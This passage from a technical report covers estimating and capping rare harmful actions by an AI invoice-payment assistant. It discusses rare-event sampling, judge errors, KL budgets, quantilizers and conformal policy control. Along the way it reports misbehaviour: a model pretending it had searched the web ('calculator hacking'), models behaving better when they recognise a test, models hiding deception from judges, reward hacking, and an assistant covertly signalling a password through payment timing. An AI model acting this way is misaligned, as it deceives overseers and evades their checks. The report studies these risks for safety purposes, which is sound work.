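Here r is how often the event happens under the sampling model, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' behavior in the tasks where the event happens, with the assistant as the first argument. When the sampling model raises the probability of every route by the same factor, χ² is zero and the formula gives the 13% above. In the example with the missed route, χ² is about 250,000 and the relative standard error is about 7,100%.

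The developer would have no warning of this, because all 50 observed payments have the same small weight, which makes the estimate look very precise. Yang and colleagues emphasize that observed weights can't show whether the sampling model covers routes missing from the sample.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, showed the problem by changing the definition of an event after drawing the samples. A small model wrote stories, and a classifier scored their toxicity. Two methods that use a separate sampling distribution, including the one from Angell and colleagues, estimated the rate of very toxic stories to within 8%. Liu and colleagues then lowered the threshold to include milder stories and reused the same samples. The two methods now gave rates of 11 and 12 in 100,000, about 60% below the true rate of 29, because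 their samples were concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The same could happen to a company that estimates the rate of unapproved payments and later decides to count duplicate payments too.

Liu and colleagues' own method draws every token from the original model, so it doesn't require a separate one. It pauses many answers at set points, sorts them into groups, then copies answers from promising groups and drops some from crowded ones. Suppose 1,000 half-finished invoice tasks each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them include a request for new bank details. The program could replace those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, and reduce the other 990 to 500 tasks that share the remaining 0.99. Half the effort then goes to the risky tasks, but their total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups.

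After the change of definition, most versions of this method still gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate, but they saved only a modest number of samples. In a test with a rate of about one in 80,000, the best versions needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that grouped unfinished stories by their current toxicity score needed 2.6 times as many as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from a story's opening how toxic it will become.

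### Estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues improve the sampling model in rounds. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model, so it doesn't concentrate on a few easy routes. The program strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even. It then draws fresh samples for the final estimate.

They tested this on 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, with rates as low as one in a billion. Such events are easy to check because every ordinary text provides evidence about them. Adding up the token's probability at each position until the token first appears gives a correct estimate on average, even if it never appears in any sample.

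For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed 92 million samples. The reduction was still more than 800-fold after accounting for the preparation of the sampling model.

More complicated events were harder. When a text had to contain three particular words in any order, the total saving was at most 11-fold. For the most common of these events, which happened in about seven texts per thousand, the method was about 150 times less efficient than plain sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative method that edits a completed text step by step and accepts or rejects each change. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this alternative found no examples of events rarer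 than about one in 100,000.

An estimate within a factor of ten would help the company distinguish one unapproved payment per million tasks from one per thousand, but it wouldn't be precise enough to confirm that the assistant makes such payments at most twice as often as the staff do. The tests also involved short texts and mostly single words, while a harmful payment may depend on hundreds of tokens and several replies from other systems.

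### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Ordinary error measures work poorly for comparing estimators of tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero and an estimate of two in a billion have the same squared error. Logarithmic error distinguishes them, but it is infinite for any estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score for an estimate p when the true probability is q:

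loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. If α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times as large. A further weighting makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event. The loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so deliberate exaggeration can't improve the score.

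The choice of α changed which method did best. Parulekar and Liu tested four estimators on language models with one, two and four layers, using events with rates from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each event was the model choosing a particular token as the most likely next one, given random input text. Their own method generally did best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more, which is probably how a company worried about fraud would set the score.

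The true rates came from 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so even these reference rates are uncertain for the rarest events.

### From one prompt to many

The rate for one prompt may be a poor estimate of the rate for a similar prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%. A company that tested only one version of a supplier's email could miss most of the risk.

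Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst prompt in a larger collection. If a share F of prompts has a rate no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. They estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the remaining 70% fairly accurately. Both groups came from the same collection, so this result doesn't show that the prediction would hold for a new kind of request.

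Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a rare event happens over a whole distribution of prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the model's answers. A fixed formula turns random numbers into prompts, typically 40 tokens long, and the method measures how severe each answer is. In one test, severity was the answer's length, and the rare event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

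The program starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest answers. It makes variations of them, accepting only those whose answers are at least as long as the cutoff, and then keeps the top 10% again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate of answers that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate used 3,700 answers. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate was 1.3%.

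These rates depend heavily on the formula that produces the prompts. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of very long answers was 30.5% with one formula and 1.8% with another. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often the behavior happens in real use. They checked their estimates against plain sampling in four settings and found good agreement, but they claim accuracy only within the range those comparisons covered. Their lowest estimate was about one in 4,000.

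RARETRAP also needs a severity score that rises gradually as the event gets closer. Answer length already rises this way, but an unapproved payment either happens or doesn't, so the company would have to find a measure of how close the assistant came to making one.

### Published rates from ChatGPT

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) published misbehavior rates for four OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, stopped each one after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the replies. After the newer model's release, they used the same judge to measure how often that model misbehaved in practice. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had begun using the method in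 its safety reviews.

The table shows how many replies the judge flagged per 100,000 in real use, along with the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
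| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

The rates come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, software that calls the models directly, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it would not cover an invoice assistant. The smallest rates also come from very few cases. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, so the 0.1 for extremism can represent at most one or two flagged replies.

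The estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. GPT-5.4 failed the harassment test 21% of the time on prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models handled them badly, but in real use the judge flagged 0.06% of its replies for harassment. When a category's rate changed by at least half between models, these difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation on the same categories.

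Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with a different system from the one used in production, a problem they have since fixed. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, because many of the rates barely changed between the two models.

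The rule of three also applies to simulation. Williams and colleagues note that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Such a sample would have about a 10% chance of containing one.

### Models that recognize a test

A measured rate can be too low if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, because their prompts came from real users.

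An agent that uses tools is harder to test this way, since it might notice that the bank's replies are fake. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. Another model simulated the tools, and a judge compared pairs of real and simulated work. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original record, the code as it was at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A company could build a simulated bank from its payment records, although the records wouldn't show how the bank would have replied to a request that nobody made.

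### Errors by the judge

Even a very accurate judge can make a tiny rate impossible to measure. If it wrongly flags one clean task in 10,000, three million tasks would produce about 300 false alarms and, at a true rate of one in a million, three real unapproved payments. An accountant could review the 303 flagged tasks instead of all three million. Unapproved payments that the judge misses are harder to deal with. If it misses half of them, the upper bound on the rate after n clean tasks rises from 3/n to 6/n.

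False alarms distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. In the first example, where the sampling model made unapproved payments in one task out of ten, a real payment had a weight of 0.00001 and an ordinary task had a weight of about 1.1. One false alarm among 500 tasks would add 0.0022 to the estimate, about 2,200 times the true rate. A person should check every flagged task with a large weight before the developer relies on the result.

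The judge may also miss the same problems the model misses, or the model may hide what it did. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge doesn't detect. To identify some kinds of deception, Williams and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning to show its intent, and they caution that future models may reason less openly. For payments, the company can avoid part of this problem by checking the bank's records against its own list of approved accounts.

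### The staff's own rate

To compare the assistant with the staff, the company also needs the staff's rate, which may be harder to measure. The published ChatGPT rates compare one model with another and don't show how often people would write something similar in the same conversations.

The office can't ask its staff to process three million test invoices, so it has to use past records. If 100,000 past tasks contain no known unapproved payment, the upper bound on the staff's rate is 30 per million, which is too high to show that the rate is one in a million. Even with three unapproved payments in three million records, the 95% range is about 0.2 to 2.9 per million. An assistant known to make ten such payments per million tasks could then be from about 3 to 50 times as likely as the staff to make one.

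The records also contain only the mistakes somebody noticed. Two independent audits can help estimate the rest. Suppose one audit finds 12 unapproved payments, the other finds 10, and six appear in both. The second audit found half of the first audit's 12, which suggests it finds about half of all unapproved payments. Its 10 would then be about half of the total, which puts the total at about 20. This method fails if some payments are hidden too well for either audit to find, as a competent fraud might be.

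The comparison must also count the same thing for the staff and the assistant. A clerk may enter a wrong account number that a colleague corrects before the money leaves. If the company counts the assistant's attempts but only the staff's completed payments, the assistant will look worse than it is. Conditions can also change. Fraudsters may send different emails once they know that software reads them, and the old records can't show how the staff would have responded to them.

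### Events nobody listed and losses of different sizes

A count covers only the events on the company's list. Williams and colleagues also used another automated system to search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that it would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such types. The search found no new type in about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4, so they could rule out, with 95% confidence, new types more common than 2.9 per 100,000 replies. For a single event known in advance, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.4 per 100,000, about seven times lower. In simulated conversations from before the release of GPT-5.1, the search would have detected calculator hacking, but that behavior was fairly common.

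A count also treats every event as equally serious. If two assistants each make one unapproved payment in a million tasks, but one typically loses $50,000 and the other $5 million, their average losses are 5 cents and $5 per task. The company can estimate the average loss by replacing h in the importance-sampling formula with the amount lost. The sampling model then has to cover the largest losses as well as the most common ones. A type of fraud that is 100 times rarer than ordinary unapproved payments but causes losses 100 times as large adds equally to the average, and a sampling model that makes the ordinary payments common may never produce it.

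## Choosing the measure that sets the budget

The company can state a tolerance, such as ten unapproved payments per million tasks, but ordinary training software has no setting for it. The developer instead chooses a penalty strength β or a target divergence, and can't tell from either how often the assistant will pay the wrong account. A likelihood-ratio cap can be derived much more directly from the tolerance, although it has drawbacks too.

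### Tuning the penalty by trial

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the KL penalty as the standard recipe. The reward model usually scores an answer once, at the end, while the penalty applies at every token. The recipe doesn't specify the penalty strength β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the starting model, and training may erase abilities that the reward doesn't measure. If β is very large, the model barely changes. Developers try values in between and keep the version that gives the best answers.

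This can work well for average quality, but it is nearly useless for rare harm. Suppose the developer tests each version on 1,000 tasks. A version that makes ten unapproved payments per million tasks has a 99% chance of making none in the test.

### Where the true reward peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how average quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the true reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the smaller models' scores.

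The true reward rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty strength. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n is 0.8 points at 1 nat, peaks at 1.25 points at 6.25 nats, and falls to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts (about 10 nats).

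A developer could use such a curve to set a KL budget at the peak. The peak came at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so a budget might carry over from a small model to a larger one, though not from one method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. They also noted that a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter behavior within a small KL budget.

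Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning left the true reward at any given divergence about the same, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for a preference for long answers changed the trade-off but didn't prevent the decline.

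Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but they had no clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They modeled the choice of an answer as a choice among random draws from a bell curve, guided by M comparisons between pairs of answers. With a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most:

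σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the braces limits what the policy can do, and the second limits what it can learn from the data. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), a larger budget can only help the policy exploit errors in the reward model. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the budget grow with ln(pM).

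The budget grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would support a budget of about 6.4 nats, and 300,000 would support 12.6. Five hundred times as much data would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a true-reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and chose the best of up to 8,192 drafts for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, ln M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. But the researchers tested only up to about 8 nats, used no human judges,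 and reweighted existing drafts instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes bell-curve rewards, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

More data doesn't make the larger budget safe for rare events. At 12.6 nats, the event bound allows a one-in-a-million payment to happen in up to 93% of tasks. The peak of the curve gives the right budget for maximizing the average score, but it doesn't account for the company's tolerance for fraud.

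*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a fixed reference forces a trade-off between stability and reward. Its method has the reference model make minimal corrections to the policy's own outputs and tightens the constraint only when those outputs get worse. Policies trained this way earned much higher rewards on dialogue and programming tasks and remained stable, although they moved far from the reference.

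*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined a simpler change, replacing the reference with the current policy about every 200 steps. This worked better than starting with a weaker penalty. The paper's explanation is that each new reference keeps the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately. In theory, seven perfectly trained rounds produce the same policy as one round with a seventh of the penalty, so a developer who uses resets still has to measure the budget from the original reference.

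### Sampling from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizers that Carey tested. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the reference's actions, keeping the relative probabilities of those actions. With q = 0.1, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the rest are never chosen.

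Since π(a) is at most ρ(a)/q, the bound on hidden cost from the first section holds with a cap of 1/q, for any cost c(a) that is never negative:

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(a)c(a)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a factor of 10 for the top tenth and 100 for the top hundredth.

No policy with the same cap earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer, which raises the probability of the highest-scoring action to its limit, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A policy that exceeds the cap for any action loses the guarantee. If it makes one action 20 times as likely, the whole hidden cost might come from that action, and the expected cost would then rise 20-fold.

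A developer can approximate a quantilizer without calculating any probabilities by drawing 100 drafts from the reference model and choosing at random among the ten best. An answer's expected number of copies among the drafts is 100 times its probability, and the program picks each copy with a probability of at most one in ten, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely. Best-of-10 has the same cap and needs a tenth of the drafts, but it sometimes picks from outside the top tenth. If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-10 raises the average score by 1.54 standard deviations and an exact quantilizer raises it by 1.75.

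MIRI's summary also answers an old worry that an agent that settles for a good-enough result might hand its task to a ruthless maximizer. A quantilizer would seldom do this if people seldom do it. For example, an invoice assistant with q = 0.1 would be at most ten times as likely as the staff to install a program that maximizes supplier ratings regardless of the consequences.

### Objections to quantilizers

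The guarantee is of little use when good outcomes are rarer than bad ones. Suppose a much better way to organize payments appears in one reference task in ten million, an unapproved payment appears in one in a million, and both score above everything else. To use the better way half the time, the assistant needs a cap of five million, which no longer limits unapproved payments. With a cap of 10, the better way would appear in only one task in a million. A poor proxy causes a similar problem. If only harmful actions score very highly, a small q selects mostly those actions, and a large q leaves mediocre behavior.

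Caps also multiply over repeated decisions. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an assistant applies a cap of 10 separately to two tasks, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely. This does no extra harm when losses add up across tasks, because the expected number of unapproved payments still rises at most tenfold. The danger is harm that depends on the combination of actions. Suppose the staff are equally likely to pay an invoice the same day or wait, and the assistant makes 40 such choices. It could choose a pattern that passes a 40-bit password to anyone who watches the payments. No single choice becomes more than twice as likely, but the probability of the whole pattern rises from about one in a trillion to certainty. A cap on all 40 choices together would prevent this, but it would leave the assistant much less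 room to improve.

Another difficulty is that people's conduct may have hidden benefits. If these can't exceed c per task, and the average hidden cost under human behavior is k, Carey proved that:

true performance ≥ proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With q = 0.1, k = 5 cents and c = $1, true performance could fall $9.50 below the proxy reward. This happens if the nine tenths of tasks that the quantilizer avoids each have a hidden benefit of $1, while the tasks it selects each have a hidden cost of $9.50. The problem is hard to see in the staff's average because the benefits nearly cancel the costs, leaving a net hidden cost of 5 cents per task.

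Carey proved that if hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. For the company, the optimizer's guarantee might be the highest possible proxy reward minus the entire bank balance, so imitation is the sensible choice. If neither costs nor benefits have a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks like paying invoices, where people can do little unrecorded good on an ordinary day, than to open-ended tasks with far-reaching consequences.

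Some critics regard a quantilizer as an ordinary optimizer with a short output. An optimizer that can write n bits chooses the best of about 2ⁿ strategies, and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does roughly the same. The equivalent output length is log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits when q is 0.1 and about 20 bits when q is one in a million. On this view, a quantilizer is no safer than a powerful system that is allowed to send only a few characters.

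The comparison is fair when the reference favors strategies that a short program can describe. It is less worrying when the reference is a good model of people, because 3.3 bits is then only enough to pick one of about ten things the staff might have done. So the objection is about the reference. As the proof about ideal imitators showed, an imitator can leave a little probability on strange behavior that is easy to describe, and a quantilizer may select it.

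### Quantilizers in simulated tasks

Carey's experiments show how far a trained network falls short of the theory. Each quantilizer learned from the best-scoring human runs, with q from 0.5 down to 0.01. The data were 901 runs of a car trying to leave a valley, 3,835 runs of a hopping robot and 380 games of pinball. For the car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. For the robot, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the optimizer leaned until the robot fell.

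Only the robot with q = 0.01 clearly improved on imitation. Larger values of q barely helped there. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, which in theory should have been the best case because the hidden reward could only be negative and the guarantee applied.

The top hundredth of the pinball data is only about four games. Carey notes that the quantilizers were trained on samples of human play instead of the full distribution, and that the trained networks only approximated the intended policies. Training on the best runs therefore doesn't enforce the cap. Selecting among drafts from the reference model does enforce it, although the cap is then relative to that model instead of to people.

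### Setting the cap from a stated risk

A quantilizer still needs somebody to choose q. *Conformal Policy Control*, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, derives the cap from a tolerance α for the average loss. A loss might be 1 for an unapproved payment and 0 otherwise. The method works as follows:

1. Run a policy whose risk is already acceptable and record its actions and losses. For the invoice assistant, this could be the reference model.
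2. Train an improved policy by any method.
3. Choose a low limit β, reduce every probability above βρ(a) to βρ(a), and rescale the probabilities to sum to one.
4. Use importance sampling on the records to estimate the risk of this clipped policy, with w as each record's weight.
5. Raise β in steps as long as the estimate stays within α, and keep the last value that passes.

The estimate includes an allowance for one more task with the worst possible loss, B, and the largest possible weight:

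estimated risk = (Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

Starting from the safe end matters because the risk may not rise steadily with β. A developer who tried every value and picked the largest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose estimated risk was too low by chance. Here, a value can be chosen only if every smaller one also passes.

The improved policy doesn't need retraining when the tolerance changes. To sample from the clipped policy, a program can draw actions from the improved policy until it accepts one, accepting each action a with probability min{1, βρ(a)/π(a)}.

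This form of clipping doesn't always keep the ratio at or below β. Suppose the improved policy pays an unapproved account in all but one task in a trillion. With β = 10, clipping reduces the probability of that payment to ten in a million, ten times the reference model's. But all other outcomes together have a probability of at most one in a trillion, so rescaling makes the payment almost certain again. The risk estimate should reveal this, since it uses the rescaled policy. A developer who wants a firm cap can use a fresh draft from the reference model after a rejection, instead of repeating the accept-or-reject step, which keeps the ratio to at most β + 1.

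### Results and limits of the method

Prinster and colleagues tested two versions of their approach. The version for medical questions set a threshold for which of a language model's claims to keep, rather than limiting a policy's ratio. It held the share of false claims at or below each target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

The other two tests did. In one, a program chose which data points to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, airfoils and healthcare use. The clipped policy kept rule violations at the chosen limit of 20%, and its prediction error still fell, sometimes below that of the unclipped policy. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles designing biological molecules. Without clipping, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than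 no limit, probably because the program wasted fewer tests on unusable sequences.

These results are useful for ordinary errors, but a tolerance of 20% or 60% is far higher than ten in a million. The table applies the method to the invoice assistant with a tolerance of ten in a million. The calculation assumes that the assistant makes unapproved payments as often as the cap allows and that other records have an average weight of 1.

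| Records from the reference model | Unapproved payments among them | Highest cap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 | 5 |
| 3 million | 3 | 7.5 |
| 10 million | 10 | 9.1 |

With 100,000 clean records, the allowance for one more task uses up the whole tolerance, so the assistant can't become any more likely to make such a payment.

Prinster and colleagues' theorem is even harder to use here. It guarantees an average loss of at most α plus an error term, which depends on how much the chosen cap could change if one record were replaced. In the last row, removing one of the ten payments would raise the cap from 9.1 to 10, or about 10%. The error term could then be about 0.1, or 10,000 times the tolerance. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but the practical method approximates them.

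The guarantee holds on average across tasks, not for each kind of task, so the assistant could exceed the tolerance on emails from new suppliers if it stayed well below it on other tasks. It also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, and Prinster and colleagues suggest recalibrating when it shifts. The guarantee covers only losses that somebody has observed, so it excludes frauds that nobody has noticed.

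### Ten payments in a million

For a single well-defined event, the company can also set the cap by dividing the rate it will tolerate by the reference model's rate. It can estimate the reference model's rate by running the model in a simulated office, and it doesn't need the staff's own rate. If the reference model makes an unapproved payment in one task in a million and the company will tolerate ten in a million, the cap is 10. If testing shows only that the reference model's rate is below two in a million, the cap should be 5.

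A quantilizer with q = 0.1 stays within the cap of 10 and has a KL divergence of up to ln 10, or 2.3 nats. To get the same protection from a KL limit alone, the company would have to set that limit at 0.000014 nats per task. The next table shows the largest improvement each limit allows if scores follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Limit that holds the event to ten in a million | Largest average gain, in standard deviations |
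|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.000014 nats | 0.005 |
| Chi-squared | 0.000081 | 0.009 |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 10 | 1.75 |

The ratio cap allows more than 300 times as much improvement as the KL limit when both keep unapproved payments equally rare. The KL limit has to be tiny because it must also rule out a policy that uses its whole KL budget to make unapproved payments more likely.

KL suits someone who cares only about the average score better. A policy that makes the best use of 2.3 nats gains 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer. If unapproved payments are the top-scoring millionth of tasks, that policy makes them in 0.46% of tasks, compared with 0.001% for the quantilizer. The worst policy that 2.3 nats permits makes them in 20%. For an office that pays invoices, 0.4 standard deviations of extra speed is too small a gain to justify that risk.

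### What the cap costs

The cap applies equally to all rare actions, good or bad. A policy could play AlphaGo's move 37, which had an estimated human probability of 1 in 10,000, in at most 1 in 1,000 such positions. Similarly, if the reference model writes "Hi", the new greeting from the section on semantic distance, in 1% of emails, the assistant may write it in at most 10%, even though nobody would mind if it always did.

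A cap on the likelihood ratio is also hard to impose on a finished model. A policy that is 10 nats from the reference typically makes its own answers about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. With a cap of 10, a program would accept about one in 2,200 of the policy's drafts and otherwise fall back on the reference. Nearly all of the improvement would disappear, even though most of those 10 nats may be harmless changes of wording. Selecting among the reference model's own drafts avoids this because it meets the cap by construction, however long the text is.

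An agent must prepare its drafts before it does anything irreversible. It can prepare 100 versions of a payment order and let the program choose one, but it can't send 100 payments and keep the best. It should also make this choice only once per task. If it selects among ten emails to the supplier and then among ten payment orders, the two caps of ten multiply to 100 for the whole task.

### The measures side by side

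| Measure | What a limit guarantees | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token KL | Very little about one event, because the total grows with length | Very low | Rare situations and a few decisive tokens |
| Trajectory KL | A loose bound on every event | Low | Large relative rises in rare events |
| Total variation | No event gains more than the limit | Hard to compute for long texts | Acts that the reference never performs |
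| Chi-squared over trajectories | A bound on the change in any average, given its spread | Noisy estimates | Events too rare to appear in the sample |
| Chi-squared over occupancy | A minimum true reward, if the proxy correlates with it | Runs of both policies and a trained discriminator | Anything the state omits |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | No event becomes more than t times as likely as under the reference model | Many drafts per task, and slow adoption of rare good ideas | Errors in the reference model |
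| Behavioral or semantic distance | No useful bound on a rare event | Human samples and a classifier or embedding | Small details and rare events |
| Event rate | A bound on listed events for the tested mix of tasks | Millions of tasks or a good sampling model, and an accurate judge | Unlisted events and new kinds of task |

KL is useful for training because it takes little computation at each token, gives the optimizer a smooth penalty and, for a fixed method, predicts roughly where average quality will peak. It may be enough for a chatbot that suggests dinner recipes, but a payment system would need a KL budget so small that training could achieve almost nothing.

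Chi-squared occupancy works better when harm builds up through many small actions, as in the insulin task. But its guarantee applies to averages, and the sampled estimate can miss the rare, large ratios that matter for fraud.

A ratio cap makes the most sense when people's past behavior is known to be acceptable and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. It protects against a fraud the company has never thought of, provided the reference model rarely makes the mistake the fraud relies on. But if the reference model is wrong about how people behave, the cap multiplies that error.

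Event rates avoid this weakness because they measure what the assistant does, regardless of how good the reference is. They also allow large harmless changes that a cap would forbid. For a company that fears three particular outcomes and can test for them, event rates may be the better budget on their own, though they don't measure any other outcome.

### A combined budget

Because these weaknesses differ, the invoice assistant should have more than one limit. The developer can create the reference model by imitation and, if necessary, fine-tune it with a KL penalty. The fine-tuned model should then be tested as a new reference, because the old measurements no longer apply to it. The cap of 10 comes from the program that chooses among the model's drafts. Before release, the company measures unapproved payments, duplicate payments and anything else its accountants worry about, under both the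 reference model and the complete assistant.

The company can use the cap to check the two measurements against each other. If the reference model makes one unapproved payment per million tasks, the assistant should make at most ten. If the company counts 50, either the estimate for the reference model is too low, the judge is flagging legitimate payments, the two tests used different tasks, or the assistant is choosing among drafts more than once per task. The company should find out which before letting the assistant pay more invoices.
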